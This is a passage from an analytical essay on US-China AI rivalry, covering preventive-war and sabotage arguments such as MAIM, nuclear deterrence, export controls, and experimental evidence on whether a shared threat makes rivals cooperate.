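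Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised several objections in a commentary on MAIM, which one of them restates in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that the threat of attack isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would be unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. The threat might not even slow anyone down, since a state could hope to reach superintelligence before it was attacked.

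Other critics also doubt that MAIM is feasible. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2025 that it would have to change to meet the conditions for deterrence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state would go to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless activity, and they cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's reply, "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work", in support.

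Of these problems, the lack of a threshold seems to me the hardest to fix with better weapons or better spies. CNAS warns that AGI may not emerge at a single moment or in a way that outsiders can observe. A slightly better AI model is not a distinct event in the way that a nuclear test or an invasion is.

MAIM also requires AI projects to remain vulnerable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if companies made their systems very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Burdette and Demelash instead favour spreading data centres out, hardening them and building spare capacity to make a preventive attack less rewarding. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, along with ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled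 forces.

The nuclear analogy supports protecting AI projects from sabotage. Under mutual assured destruction, states protect their weapons and leave their cities exposed, so a surprise attack can't disarm anyone. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), they would have to leave their AI projects exposed, and a successful surprise attack could put the attacker ahead. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found a similar incentive to attack in a model of the United States and China. If the two countries play only once, both choose sabotage, although cooperation would bring more growth. Governments may well sabotage each other's AI projects, but that would not create a stable peace.

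### Would nuclear deterrence survive superintelligence?

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that a state with superintelligence still could not safely attack a nuclear power. If he is right, the case for preventive war fails.

Fearon reasons that to escape nuclear retaliation, the state would need either to destroy all its enemy's weapons in one strike or to build a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys or choose its movements by tossing coins, and no intelligence could predict the tosses without information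 it doesn't have. A cyberattack on the enemy's command system might work, but only for a while, so the state would have to follow it with physical attacks or the overthrow of the enemy's government.

Perfect defence looks even harder to achieve. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state that gave up on missiles could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities or hide them on the seabed.

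Great wealth would not change this. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. He concludes that the fear of a rival getting AGI first does not justify panic or a pre-emptive attack.

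Rendall and colleagues reply that people speculating about what superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers this kind of objection by arguing that if we may imagine any ability that physics allows, the only policy that makes sense is to destroy all AI research everywhere at once. I think he is right that such reasoning doesn't help us choose a policy, and I find his account of the physical obstacles persuasive.

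His argument is weaker on timing. Many of his countermeasures would take years, and he accepts that a state with AI could become better at a first strike before its enemy had adapted. He thinks a deliberate attack in that interval is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. The countermeasures are also alarming in themselves. Great powers could still deter each other by hiding nuclear bombs in each other's cities, but this would not make the world safe.

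Governments may also not believe Fearon's argument. In the same volume, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do, whether or not they are right. Fearon's argument therefore gives leaders a good reason not to start a preventive war, but it is only a moderately good reason to expect that they won't.

### When both sides expect to win

States can also go to war because they disagree about who is stronger, even if neither expects its position to get worse. In the earlier example, each side had an even chance of winning. Suppose instead that each believes its own chance is 70 percent. After costs, each side then expects war to be worth 60, and no division of 100 can give both that much.

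AI makes such disagreements more likely. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise and often misleading. Even public estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models differ, and they provide little information about military use. A state may also enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy has already broken into its systems.

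Fearon draws a more reassuring conclusion from the last point. Secret intrusions are dangerous mainly to governments that trust their own equipment too much. Commanders who know that someone may have penetrated their systems will be less confident that any complicated operation will succeed, and when both sides have this doubt, war becomes slightly less likely.

Experts disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI when nobody knows what anyone else has, so a quick and open race could be safer than a slow one. Miles Brundage considers speed the problem, because competitors cut corners to achieve it. Kreps's remedy also depends on openness, which racing discourages. A quick race in secret would involve both uncertainty about rivals' capabilities and cut corners.

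### Less time to decide

An AI race would also speed up the automation of warfare. As weapons and cyberattacks become faster, leaders have less time to work out what is happening and decide how to respond. Rendall and colleagues fear that some governments will let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Several have given assurances that they won't, but some nuclear powers may not keep to them. The Soviet "dead hand" system, meant to allow retaliation even if an attack had killed the leadership, is a precedent. Automation might appeal most to a weaker state that is losing ground and fears it will have no chance to respond to an attack.

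AI's abilities develop unevenly. A system that surpasses people at most tasks, and might decide more rationally than a frightened president, may still miss something a person would grasp at once. It may also reproduce its designers' biases, and opponents can manipulate it with misleading inputs. People who keep the formal power to decide may come to rely too heavily on its advice, particularly in a crisis.

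These worries don't depend entirely on whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. A government that merely fears a disarming strike has reason to shorten its procedures and be ready to launch on less evidence. Fearon mentions that a state worried about enemies hijacking its missiles could program them before launch and cut off later contact. This would preserve deterrence because nobody could recall the missiles, but he admits it would be dangerous.

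This route to war has the least direct evidence, because the case for it rests on one Soviet system and the known faults of current AI. But it doesn't require anything close to superintelligence.

### Taiwan

The other routes to war start with AI, but the dispute over Taiwan is much older. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to escalate to war. Fearon's auction helps explain why, since each side will accept more nuclear risk the more it cares about what is at stake. The advanced chips made in Taiwan give both sides another reason to care.

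A state could also attack a rival's AI programme without bombing its homeland by cutting off its supply of chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists destroying chip supply chains among the more extreme forms of sabotage. A government unwilling to strike data centres in China or the United States might think it less provocative to blockade or destroy chip factories in Taiwan, and it could be badly wrong. The less China depends on Taiwanese chips, the less it would lose from such a disruption compared with the United States.

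AI could also affect the fighting. Fearon doubts that it could ever defeat a nuclear deterrent, but he takes this possibility more seriously. Better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and the United States could protect them by making its launchers mobile and harder to find. In the long run he expects AI to favour defenders, since attackers have to expose themselves to cross ground. But Beijing could still decide to attack if it believed it had a temporary advantage.

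### What a calmer world would change

Preventive war depends most on division. In the example, B attacks because it expects A to exploit its new power, and it would expect this much less if the two were friends. Burdette and Demelash make the same assumption when they describe the state most likely to attack as one that fears a hostile rival. Good relations wouldn't remove the problem completely, because governments change, and a government that suddenly became all-powerful might change its intentions.

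However, a state might attack even without hostility. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that a state might sabotage a foreign project because it fears the developers will lose control of it. The danger that is supposed to unite rivals could therefore provoke an attack. A friendly government would presumably ask for an explanation and an inspection first, and would be more likely than a rival to get them.

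AI would still be hard to measure if rivalry eased, because the difficulty comes from the technology. But states that aren't contemplating war can tolerate not knowing which of them would win one, and they can show each other more. States would also still depend on Taiwan's chip factories, but this would be a commercial risk, since the dependence becomes a cause of war only when combined with the dispute over the island.

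Automated nuclear command would be harder to get rid of. The danger requires only two nuclear powers that fear a surprise attack, and they need not be the two that lead in AI. Better relations between Washington and Beijing would therefore not remove the danger where other nuclear rivals kept weapons ready to launch at short notice.

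## Whether states are racing, and whether division can protect

The case that rivalry leads to carelessness or war rests on the assumption that the United States and China are racing towards superintelligence, or soon will be. Some scholars doubt that China is racing. Others accept that the two countries are rivals but think their division protects the world from something worse.

### The race as a fiction

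In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues against the idea that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to dominate the world permanently. He writes, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he grants that AI may at some point allow the leader to make its advantage permanent, but he thinks the story is wrong about Beijing's intentions.

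Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by a journalist who has written a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh, traces the idea of a race to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan alarmed American defence and technology circles. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Companies have since cited China to argue for looser copyright rules, faster data centre construction and bigger Pentagon budgets for AI, and against a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models.

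People can profit from warning of an AI race and still be right, so the Chinese government's actions are better evidence than their motives. China's AI+ Initiative, the main blueprint for using AI across the economy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The five-year plan of March 2026 refers only to exploring ways to develop general AI. The government has also not pooled the country's computing power, which it would need to do for a serious state project to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues add that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

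### What China wants and what it can afford

Many people who study Chinese policy say the government is mainly interested in putting AI to use. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers focus on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, thinks Beijing does want to dominate, but by getting the rest of the world to use cheap, open-weight Chinese models. States competing for users are still rivals, but second place is worth having, so the winner's advantage is smaller than in a race for a decisive weapon.

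Evidence about Chinese companies has begun to point the other way. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) cites a leaked transcript of a May investor meeting that shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is set on building AGI. Moonshot has stated the same goal. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) says that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

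The Communist Party has also begun to discuss the subject. In November 2026 its theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who follows Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article may express only the journal's own view, but it treats superintelligence as a danger, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the race story.

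China's spending looks modest for a country in an all-out race. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) expects Chinese capital spending on AI to double this year to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), but puts the country's build-out at 15 to 20 percent of the American level. Dollar comparisons can mislead, though. Wallstreetcn's *AI大战*, a summary of Goldman Sachs research, notes that data centres cost far less to build in China and that by mid-2025 the country had 60 percent of American data-centre capacity. The state also plans to invest 2 trillion yuan in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, or about $60 billion a year. Even if we add that $60 billion to the $100 billion Goldman expects from the four largest Chinese data-centre operators in 2026, the total is only about a fifth of the $750 billion it expects from five American ones.

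But low spending is weak evidence of low ambition. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes Liang as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for laboratories with few advanced chips and less capital. Laboratories that avoid this bet because of scarcity may make it once they have more chips and capital.

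On this evidence, Ó hÉigeartaigh is right so far about China's government, but the argument is weaker for its companies. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The race among companies is much better documented.

The distinction may matter less than it seems, because in a trust dilemma a false belief about a rival is enough to start a real race. Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore worries that the story could be self-fulfilling. The direct evidence for this is anecdotal. At an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the American government's new AI plan, which opens by announcing a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. Chinese companies may also be turning to AGI simply because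 American models have shown what is possible, and a change in American rhetoric would not affect that.

### How divided are the rules?

*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) reports that international bodies' AI policies have converged. We would expect the opposite if rivalry had thoroughly split the world. The finding comes from the AIxGEO project at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, whose researchers had expected fragmentation. They examined 1,041 policy documents, covering a decade, from nine bodies, including the United Nations, NATO, the African Union, the G20 and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The bodies share several priorities: accountability for algorithms' decisions, help for workers, data protection, cooperation on security, and uses of AI in health and climate policy.

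The bodies differ over methods. On transparency, APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, wants officials to approve the use of AI in decisions beforehand. ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms, while the G20 relies on common principles that each member applies in its own way. Turbov calls these arrangements functionally equivalent because he thinks they all let people examine, contest and correct what AI systems decide. He expects this kind of agreement to last, since each body reached it by facing the same problems and no change of government can cancel it.

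Turbov's evidence of convergence should be treated with caution. He doesn't explain how the researchers coded the documents or what counted as a match, and almost any two policies will match if the categories are broad enough. He also names only eight of the nine bodies. His example of equivalence is doubtful, since telling people that an AI system helped to decide their case doesn't by itself give them a way to challenge the decision. The bodies are also less independent than he suggests. The United States belongs to six of the eight he names and China to four, so the same governments helped to write many of the documents. Turbov himself says the G20 endorsed principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted in 2019.

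Agreement of this kind constrains governments very little. The OECD principles are not binding, and NATO's board for putting its own principles into practice covers only one alliance. More importantly for the dispute about racing, none of the shared priorities would limit who may train the most powerful models or how fast.

Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, describes something close to deadlock. The United States has most of the leading companies and sees no reason to restrain them through treaties when it could regulate them at home. China can't accept verification that would give outsiders access to secret model weights. International bodies can't force either country to comply, and the United Nations' consensus rules tend to weaken its agreements. Even national regulators are weak. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for two years, which is less than the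 major laboratories spend in a week. Chatham House concludes that lasting rules may come only after a crisis. It assumes that AGI is the main goal on both sides, which the evidence about China's government doesn't support, but the obstacles would exist anyway.

These two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because AIxGEO studied what international bodies recommend, while Chatham House asks what anyone can enforce. Governments can easily agree on goals that require nothing of them.

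So far, the technology has divided more by product than by continent. Chips have split the most. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire describes two separate production systems, an American one that manufactures largely in Taiwan and a Chinese one that now designs and makes its chips at home, and he attributes the split to regulation. Standards are heading the same way. Zhang (2026) notes that in April 2026 the United States tightened its restrictions on electronics-testing laboratories in China. But models still cross the divide, and the Lowy Institute observes that some American technology companies use Chinese ones. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, written during Donald Trump's first term, had warned of a geographical split, with Europe and the Americas using American technology and Asia and Africa using Chinese.

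### A lead that buys time

Some people doubt that rivalry and division make AI more dangerous. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the risk of losing control of AI was a reason to race. He wrote that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could "cash in" part of that lead and use the extra time to make its AI safe. It could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

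In the Armstrong model, a bigger lead makes the leader safer, but only because the leader has no use for any lead beyond what it needs to win. A real company can turn the extra lead into profit, and a government can turn it into military power. A bigger lead therefore improves safety only if the leader spends the extra time on it.

American developers have not always used their lead in this way. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage notes that around 2023 companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months. By 2025, outside testing typically took a few days to a few weeks. He thinks the change is due partly to better procedures and partly to stiffer competition. OpenAI's pause in 2026 shows that a leading company can choose otherwise.

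No single American company can use the lead over China to wait, because its domestic competitors are much closer behind. Washington would have to make them all wait together. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the government wants to, because the Trump administration has announced that it seeks global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control.

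A rival could also erase the lead by stealing the models. Brundage thinks the leading companies are far from ready to stop skilled state hackers from doing this, and thieves might use the models more recklessly than the developers would. Aschenbrenner's plan also requires China to eventually accept American terms without first going to war to avoid them, which Rendall and colleagues think could be hard to achieve.

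A lead can therefore make AI safer if it is large, if spies can't erase it, and if the government requires its own companies to use it for safety. Washington has the most control over the last condition, but talk of a race makes that condition harder to meet, because companies cite China as the reason not to regulate them.

### Do export controls help?

The leading state can also gain time by slowing the follower. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted Chinese access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, partly because officials feared that whoever built AGI first would gain lasting dominance. The Trump administration has been less consistent. David Sacks, then its chief adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own, and the government allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under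 certain conditions. In November 2026 it tightened the rules again.

Controls seem to slow Chinese companies down. Many had been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia. After the new rules restricted this, Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next main model, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Moonshot warned that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. In the long run, money may hold China back more than chips do. Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium's study, told the New York Times that financing would probably be "more decisive", as ChinaTechNews' *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) reports. If so, some of the delay attributed to controls would have happened without them.

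The main objection to controls is that they provoke the country they slow. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect, in which China retaliates against each American restriction and the United States responds with harsher ones. If cornered, China might look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

In the Armstrong model, provocation could cancel out the benefit of controls. Suppose capabilities are public and controls widen the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.3. If enmity stays at ½, the leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If the controls also raise enmity to ¾, safety stays at 0.4, and if they raise it to 1, safety falls to 0.3. Nobody has measured how much controls increase enmity. A doubling seems unlikely, because enmity also depends on the size of the prize, which controls don't affect.

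Controls also become less effective as China adapts. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to domestic suppliers. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, reports that ByteDance had already begun to shift its spending in May, before the latest rules and partly because Beijing wanted it to. Switching will hurt Chinese developers for now, since domestic chips are worse. But each company that switches reduces the leverage the United States gains from withholding American chips or offering them in exchange for restraint.

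Controls are therefore more likely to help than harm in the next year or two, provided the United States uses the time gained for safety or bargaining. They are harder to defend as a permanent policy, because the resentment they cause persists even as the delay shrinks.

### Several centres of power

Some people fear a united world more than a divided one, because rival powers at least prevent any one government from ruling everybody. If a single authority controlled superintelligence and turned tyrannical, nobody outside it could resist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world order with one supreme decision-maker a singleton. Such an authority might begin as a well-intentioned international project and later fall into the hands of a faction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable, so uniting under one authority might be a permanent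 mistake.

This is a serious argument against a world monopoly on AI, but it does little to justify a race. If the race ends with one winner, as believers in the dominance doctrine expect, rivalry only postpones the singleton and lets whoever moves fastest choose the ruler. Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States too.

The argument is stronger if no lead is decisive. Sheehan, like Fearon, doubts that superintelligence would let China disable American nuclear forces. The Lowy Institute expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones succeed, much as the United States lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Power would then remain divided without anyone having to race to keep it that way.

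Division also creates more opportunities for disaster. If each project independently had a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence, the chance of at least one failure would be 19 percent with two projects and 41 percent with five. These numbers are invented, but more projects would mean more risk whenever one failure is enough to ruin everyone.

Division may also keep safety research from spreading. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can build on American alignment research, the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend. Relying on that research is risky even when the Americans publish it, and would be much riskier if they stopped.

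States could avoid both a world monopoly and uncontrolled rivalry by agreeing that nobody will build certain systems and checking that the others comply. This would not require a central laboratory that had those systems itself. Inspectors could abuse their power, but they would have much less of it than the owners of a superintelligence. Chatham House's account suggests that even this would be difficult, for reasons that have little to do with fear of tyranny.

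### Would a faster race be calmer?

Sarah Kreps prefers a quick and open race to a long period of uncertainty before AGI. She compares such a period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. It could, for instance, forecast the economic damage from sanctions or estimate how a rival would respond to a blockade. She considers a single system under United Nations control implausible, so she proposes that governments and companies build their own systems and agree on how to test them and report the results, so that rivals would at least start from similar forecasts.

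Her argument assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results and estimates of computing power, though she admits that a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides could put itself at a disadvantage. It also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. In the same volume, Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, the uncertain period is already short, so hurrying would reduce uncertainty only a little but take away a large share of the time left for safety work.

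Her historical example also counts against her. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis came afterwards, so the confusion did not end once both sides had the bomb. Forecasting systems might not end it either. Chinese leaders have little reason to trust an American model's prediction of what China will do, and a government with a much better model than its rival's could use it to plan an attack as well as to avoid one.

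Kreps is more convincing about openness than about speed. To make progress visible, she recommends measures such as tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring data centres' energy use. Governments could adopt all of these while development slowed.

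## What makes a common enemy unite rivals

Writers who expect AI to bring the United States and China together are repeating an idea that Ronald Reagan put to Mikhail Gorbachev. On 19 November 1985, the first day of their Geneva summit, Reagan replied to a toast by imagining aliens approaching on Halley's Comet to attack the Earth. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Impromptu Toasts by the Two Principals* (1985), he thought the news would "unite all the peoples of the world", and had just told the Soviet foreign minister the same thing.

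Two weeks later Reagan told pupils at an American high school that he had also made the point to Gorbachev in private, according to the transcript at the Reagan Library (1985). The American record of their first private talk, the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1985), does not include this remark. But Gorbachev recalled in 2009 that Reagan had asked him about it on a walk with only their interpreters present, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Reagan and Gorbachev Agreed to Pause the Cold War*. Reagan may well have raised it more than once.

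Gorbachev answered publicly in February 1987, in *Speech given by the General Secretary of the Central Committee* (Gorbachev, 1987). He did not dispute that the two countries would unite against an invasion, but he thought it more important to deal with "the troubles that have already entered our common home", above all nuclear weapons. That September, Reagan told the United Nations how quickly the world's differences would vanish if it faced aliens, then asked whether war was not already an alien force among us (Reagan Library, 1987). Both men had moved from an invader to a danger that their own governments had built, but they disagreed on what to do about it. In the same two speeches, Gorbachev attacked the American plan for missile defence and Reagan defended it.

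The columnist Thomas Friedman has applied the idea to AI. In *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, he argued in 2025 that superintelligent machines would be a "new species" and that the two countries would have no choice but to cooperate while they competed. Before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he compared the moment to Richard Nixon's 1972 meeting with Mao Zedong, which made the United States and China tacit allies against the Soviet Union (*US, China have a common foe. It's not the USSR*, Oman Observer, 2026). Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, takes hope from two films, *The Wandering Earth* and *Project Hail Mary*, in which people of different nations work together to survive. Thomas Greminger makes the more modest claim in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that a shared perception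 of threat may be enough to bring rivals to the negotiating table.

The rivals in these comparisons did not create their common enemy. Washington and Beijing faced the Soviet Union, and in the films the danger comes from a dying sun or from microbes that dim the sun. The nearest equivalent in AI is a terrorist or criminal with a powerful model, who accounts for much of the threat in Friedman's 2026 column. The "new species" is different because American and Chinese companies would create it. Friedman concedes that neither government will be eager to accept limits that could slow its AI industry. Wong's proposals are also modest for a danger of extinction. He wants a joint list of warning signs, cooperation against malicious users and more academic exchange, none of which would limit what either country builds.

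### When does an outside threat create unity?

The German sociologist Georg Simmel argued in 1908 that conflict with outsiders unites a group, because a group at war can't allow the quarrels it tolerates in peacetime. He also saw that the same pressure could break a group up permanently. In *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), the American sociologist Lewis Coser added two conditions for conflict to unite a group. Members must already think the group is worth preserving, and they must believe that the threat is to all of them, not just some.

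In *Conflict and Cohesion*, Stein (1976) reviewed evidence from sociology, anthropology, psychology and political science on whether an outside threat unites a group. He found that people often assumed it does and could easily give examples, but that it does not always. Threats united groups best when the group already had some cohesion, the threat affected all its members, and they believed a joint effort would help. If members think nothing can be done, or that only some of them are in danger, a threat may divide them instead.

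Sailors in wartime meet these conditions unusually well. *Workers Under Stress* describes studies from the Second World War in which people under stress banded together more than usual, and cites a 1946 study of white seamen's attitudes towards Black seamen as showing roughly the same effect. A crew shares a ship and a captain, and no one can sail the ship alone. The United States and China have no authority over them both, and little cohesion to begin with. Losing control of AI would threaten both countries, but each will think a joint effort worthwhile only if it expects the other to do its part.

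Fear can also have unwelcome effects. *The Conflict–Cohesion Hypothesis* (2011), a review of later work, notes that conflict between groups encourages stereotypes as well as self-sacrifice. In *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict*, researchers put 31 groups of male college students through a simulated conflict, and large increases in perceived threat went with worse problem-solving. The students faced other groups rather than a common danger, so this doesn't directly test the shared-threat claim, but it is a reason to doubt that frightened governments will think clearly about whom to fear.

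The best-known theory of why states ally is Stephen Walt's. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), he argued that they unite against whichever state threatens them most, even if it isn't the strongest. How threatening a state is depends on its overall power, nearness, ability to attack and apparent intentions. Walt studied 36 alliances formed in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that shared ideology mattered much less than shared threats. This supports the hope that very different governments can cooperate, as capitalist and communist ones did against Hitler.

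For AI today, however, Walt's theory suggests that the rivals will arm against each other. Washington already sees that China has a large economy, forces close to American allies and the means to attack them, and it distrusts China's intentions. A superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so it has no power or intentions. A government that ranks threats as Walt describes will put its rival first, and building AI is one way to guard against that rival.

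### Robbers Cave

The most famous experiment on reconciling hostile groups took place at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma, in 1954. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues chose 22 boys, about eleven years old and from similar backgrounds, and divided them into two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles. The groups spent the first week apart. The staff then set them against each other in a tournament with prizes, and the boys soon burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins.

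Bringing the groups together for meals and films did not help, since the boys threw food at each other during the meals. Sherif then gave them problems that neither group could solve alone. The camp's water supply failed, and the staff suggested that vandals might have damaged it. The boys had to pool their money to rent a film. A truck meant to fetch food would not start, so both groups pulled it with the rope they had used for tug-of-war.

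The boys went back to insulting each other soon after the first of these tasks, but over several tasks their attitudes changed. Among the Rattlers, the share of friends chosen from the other group rose from 6 to 36 percent, and among the Eagles it rose from 8 to 23 percent. Most of the boys chose to go home on the same bus.

Sherif had attempted a similar study the year before at Middle Grove in New York State, but it failed. He let the boys make friends before he divided them. His staff then tried to start a feud by damaging and stealing the boys' belongings, but the friendships held. As Gina Perry recounts in *The Lost Boys* (2018), the boys began to suspect the adults, and Sherif called the experiment off. This fits Coser's and Stein's point about prior cohesion, since the boys were already friends when the trouble came, and if anything it united them against the staff.

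Sherif had also tried a literal common enemy. At a camp in 1949, he eased hostility between two groups by having them play softball together against visitors from a nearby town. He did not rely on this method at Robbers Cave, because it makes peace between two groups by giving them a third to oppose.

The Robbers Cave results are encouraging about repeated practical cooperation, but they don't transfer easily to AI. Sherif's study covered one small camp and had no comparison group, so its evidence is weak. Adults also arranged the problems for the boys, who could see when each one was solved. More importantly, neither group had caused the problems, as far as the boys knew, and neither had anything to gain by leaving them unsolved. With AI, the rivals would be helping to cause the shared threat and benefiting from what causes it, as if the camp's water had run out because both groups were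 selling it.

### Paying to prevent a disaster

Researchers have studied dangers of that kind with games played for money. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a 2008 experiment in which the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave €40 to each player in a group of six. In each of ten rounds, every player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. Otherwise they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing it all, depending on the version of the game.

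If the group reached the target, a player who had paid a fair share of €20 kept the other €20 for certain. If nobody paid, each player could expect €40 × (1 − *p*), where *p* was the probability of disaster, or €4 at 90 percent, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent. Reaching the target was therefore clearly worth paying for only at 90 percent. Even then, a player who expected the others to give nothing did best to give nothing too, since no one could reach €120 alone. This makes the 90 percent version a trust dilemma with six players.

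Five of the ten groups facing a 90 percent risk reached the target, and the other five only just missed it. "All groups should have made it," Milinski told the news agency IPS, which reported that some players had stopped paying in the hope that others would make up the difference. One group in ten reached the target when the risk was 50 percent, and none did when it was 10 percent.

By the same arithmetic, if a joint effort would remove the danger completely, each party should be willing to give up any fraction of what it has below *p*. Wong cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction within three decades. A government that accepted this estimate should be willing to give up nearly 10 to 20 percent of what it has, which is less than the half that Milinski's players had to give up. A government that put the risk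 at one in a thousand would give up less than a thousandth.

Partners with unequal resources must also agree on how much each will contribute. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a version of the game in which a computer made three players pay the maximum for the first three rounds while the other three paid nothing. Once all six could choose, the players who had kept their money still paid much less. Groups did far better when everyone could announce how much they intended to give, because the richer players could then signal that they would make up for the poorer ones. The United States and China would face a similar dispute, since a joint slowdown would reduce the leader's lead and might fix the follower in second place.

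### A threshold that nobody knows

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they needed to collect. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied what happens when people don't know this. They divided 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost a larger sum.

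The students first proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, though neither was binding. Some groups knew both the threshold and the loss. For the others, a spinning wheel settled one or both after everyone had chosen:

| What was uncertain | Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Groups that avoided disaster | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
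| The loss | 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| The threshold | 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both | 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

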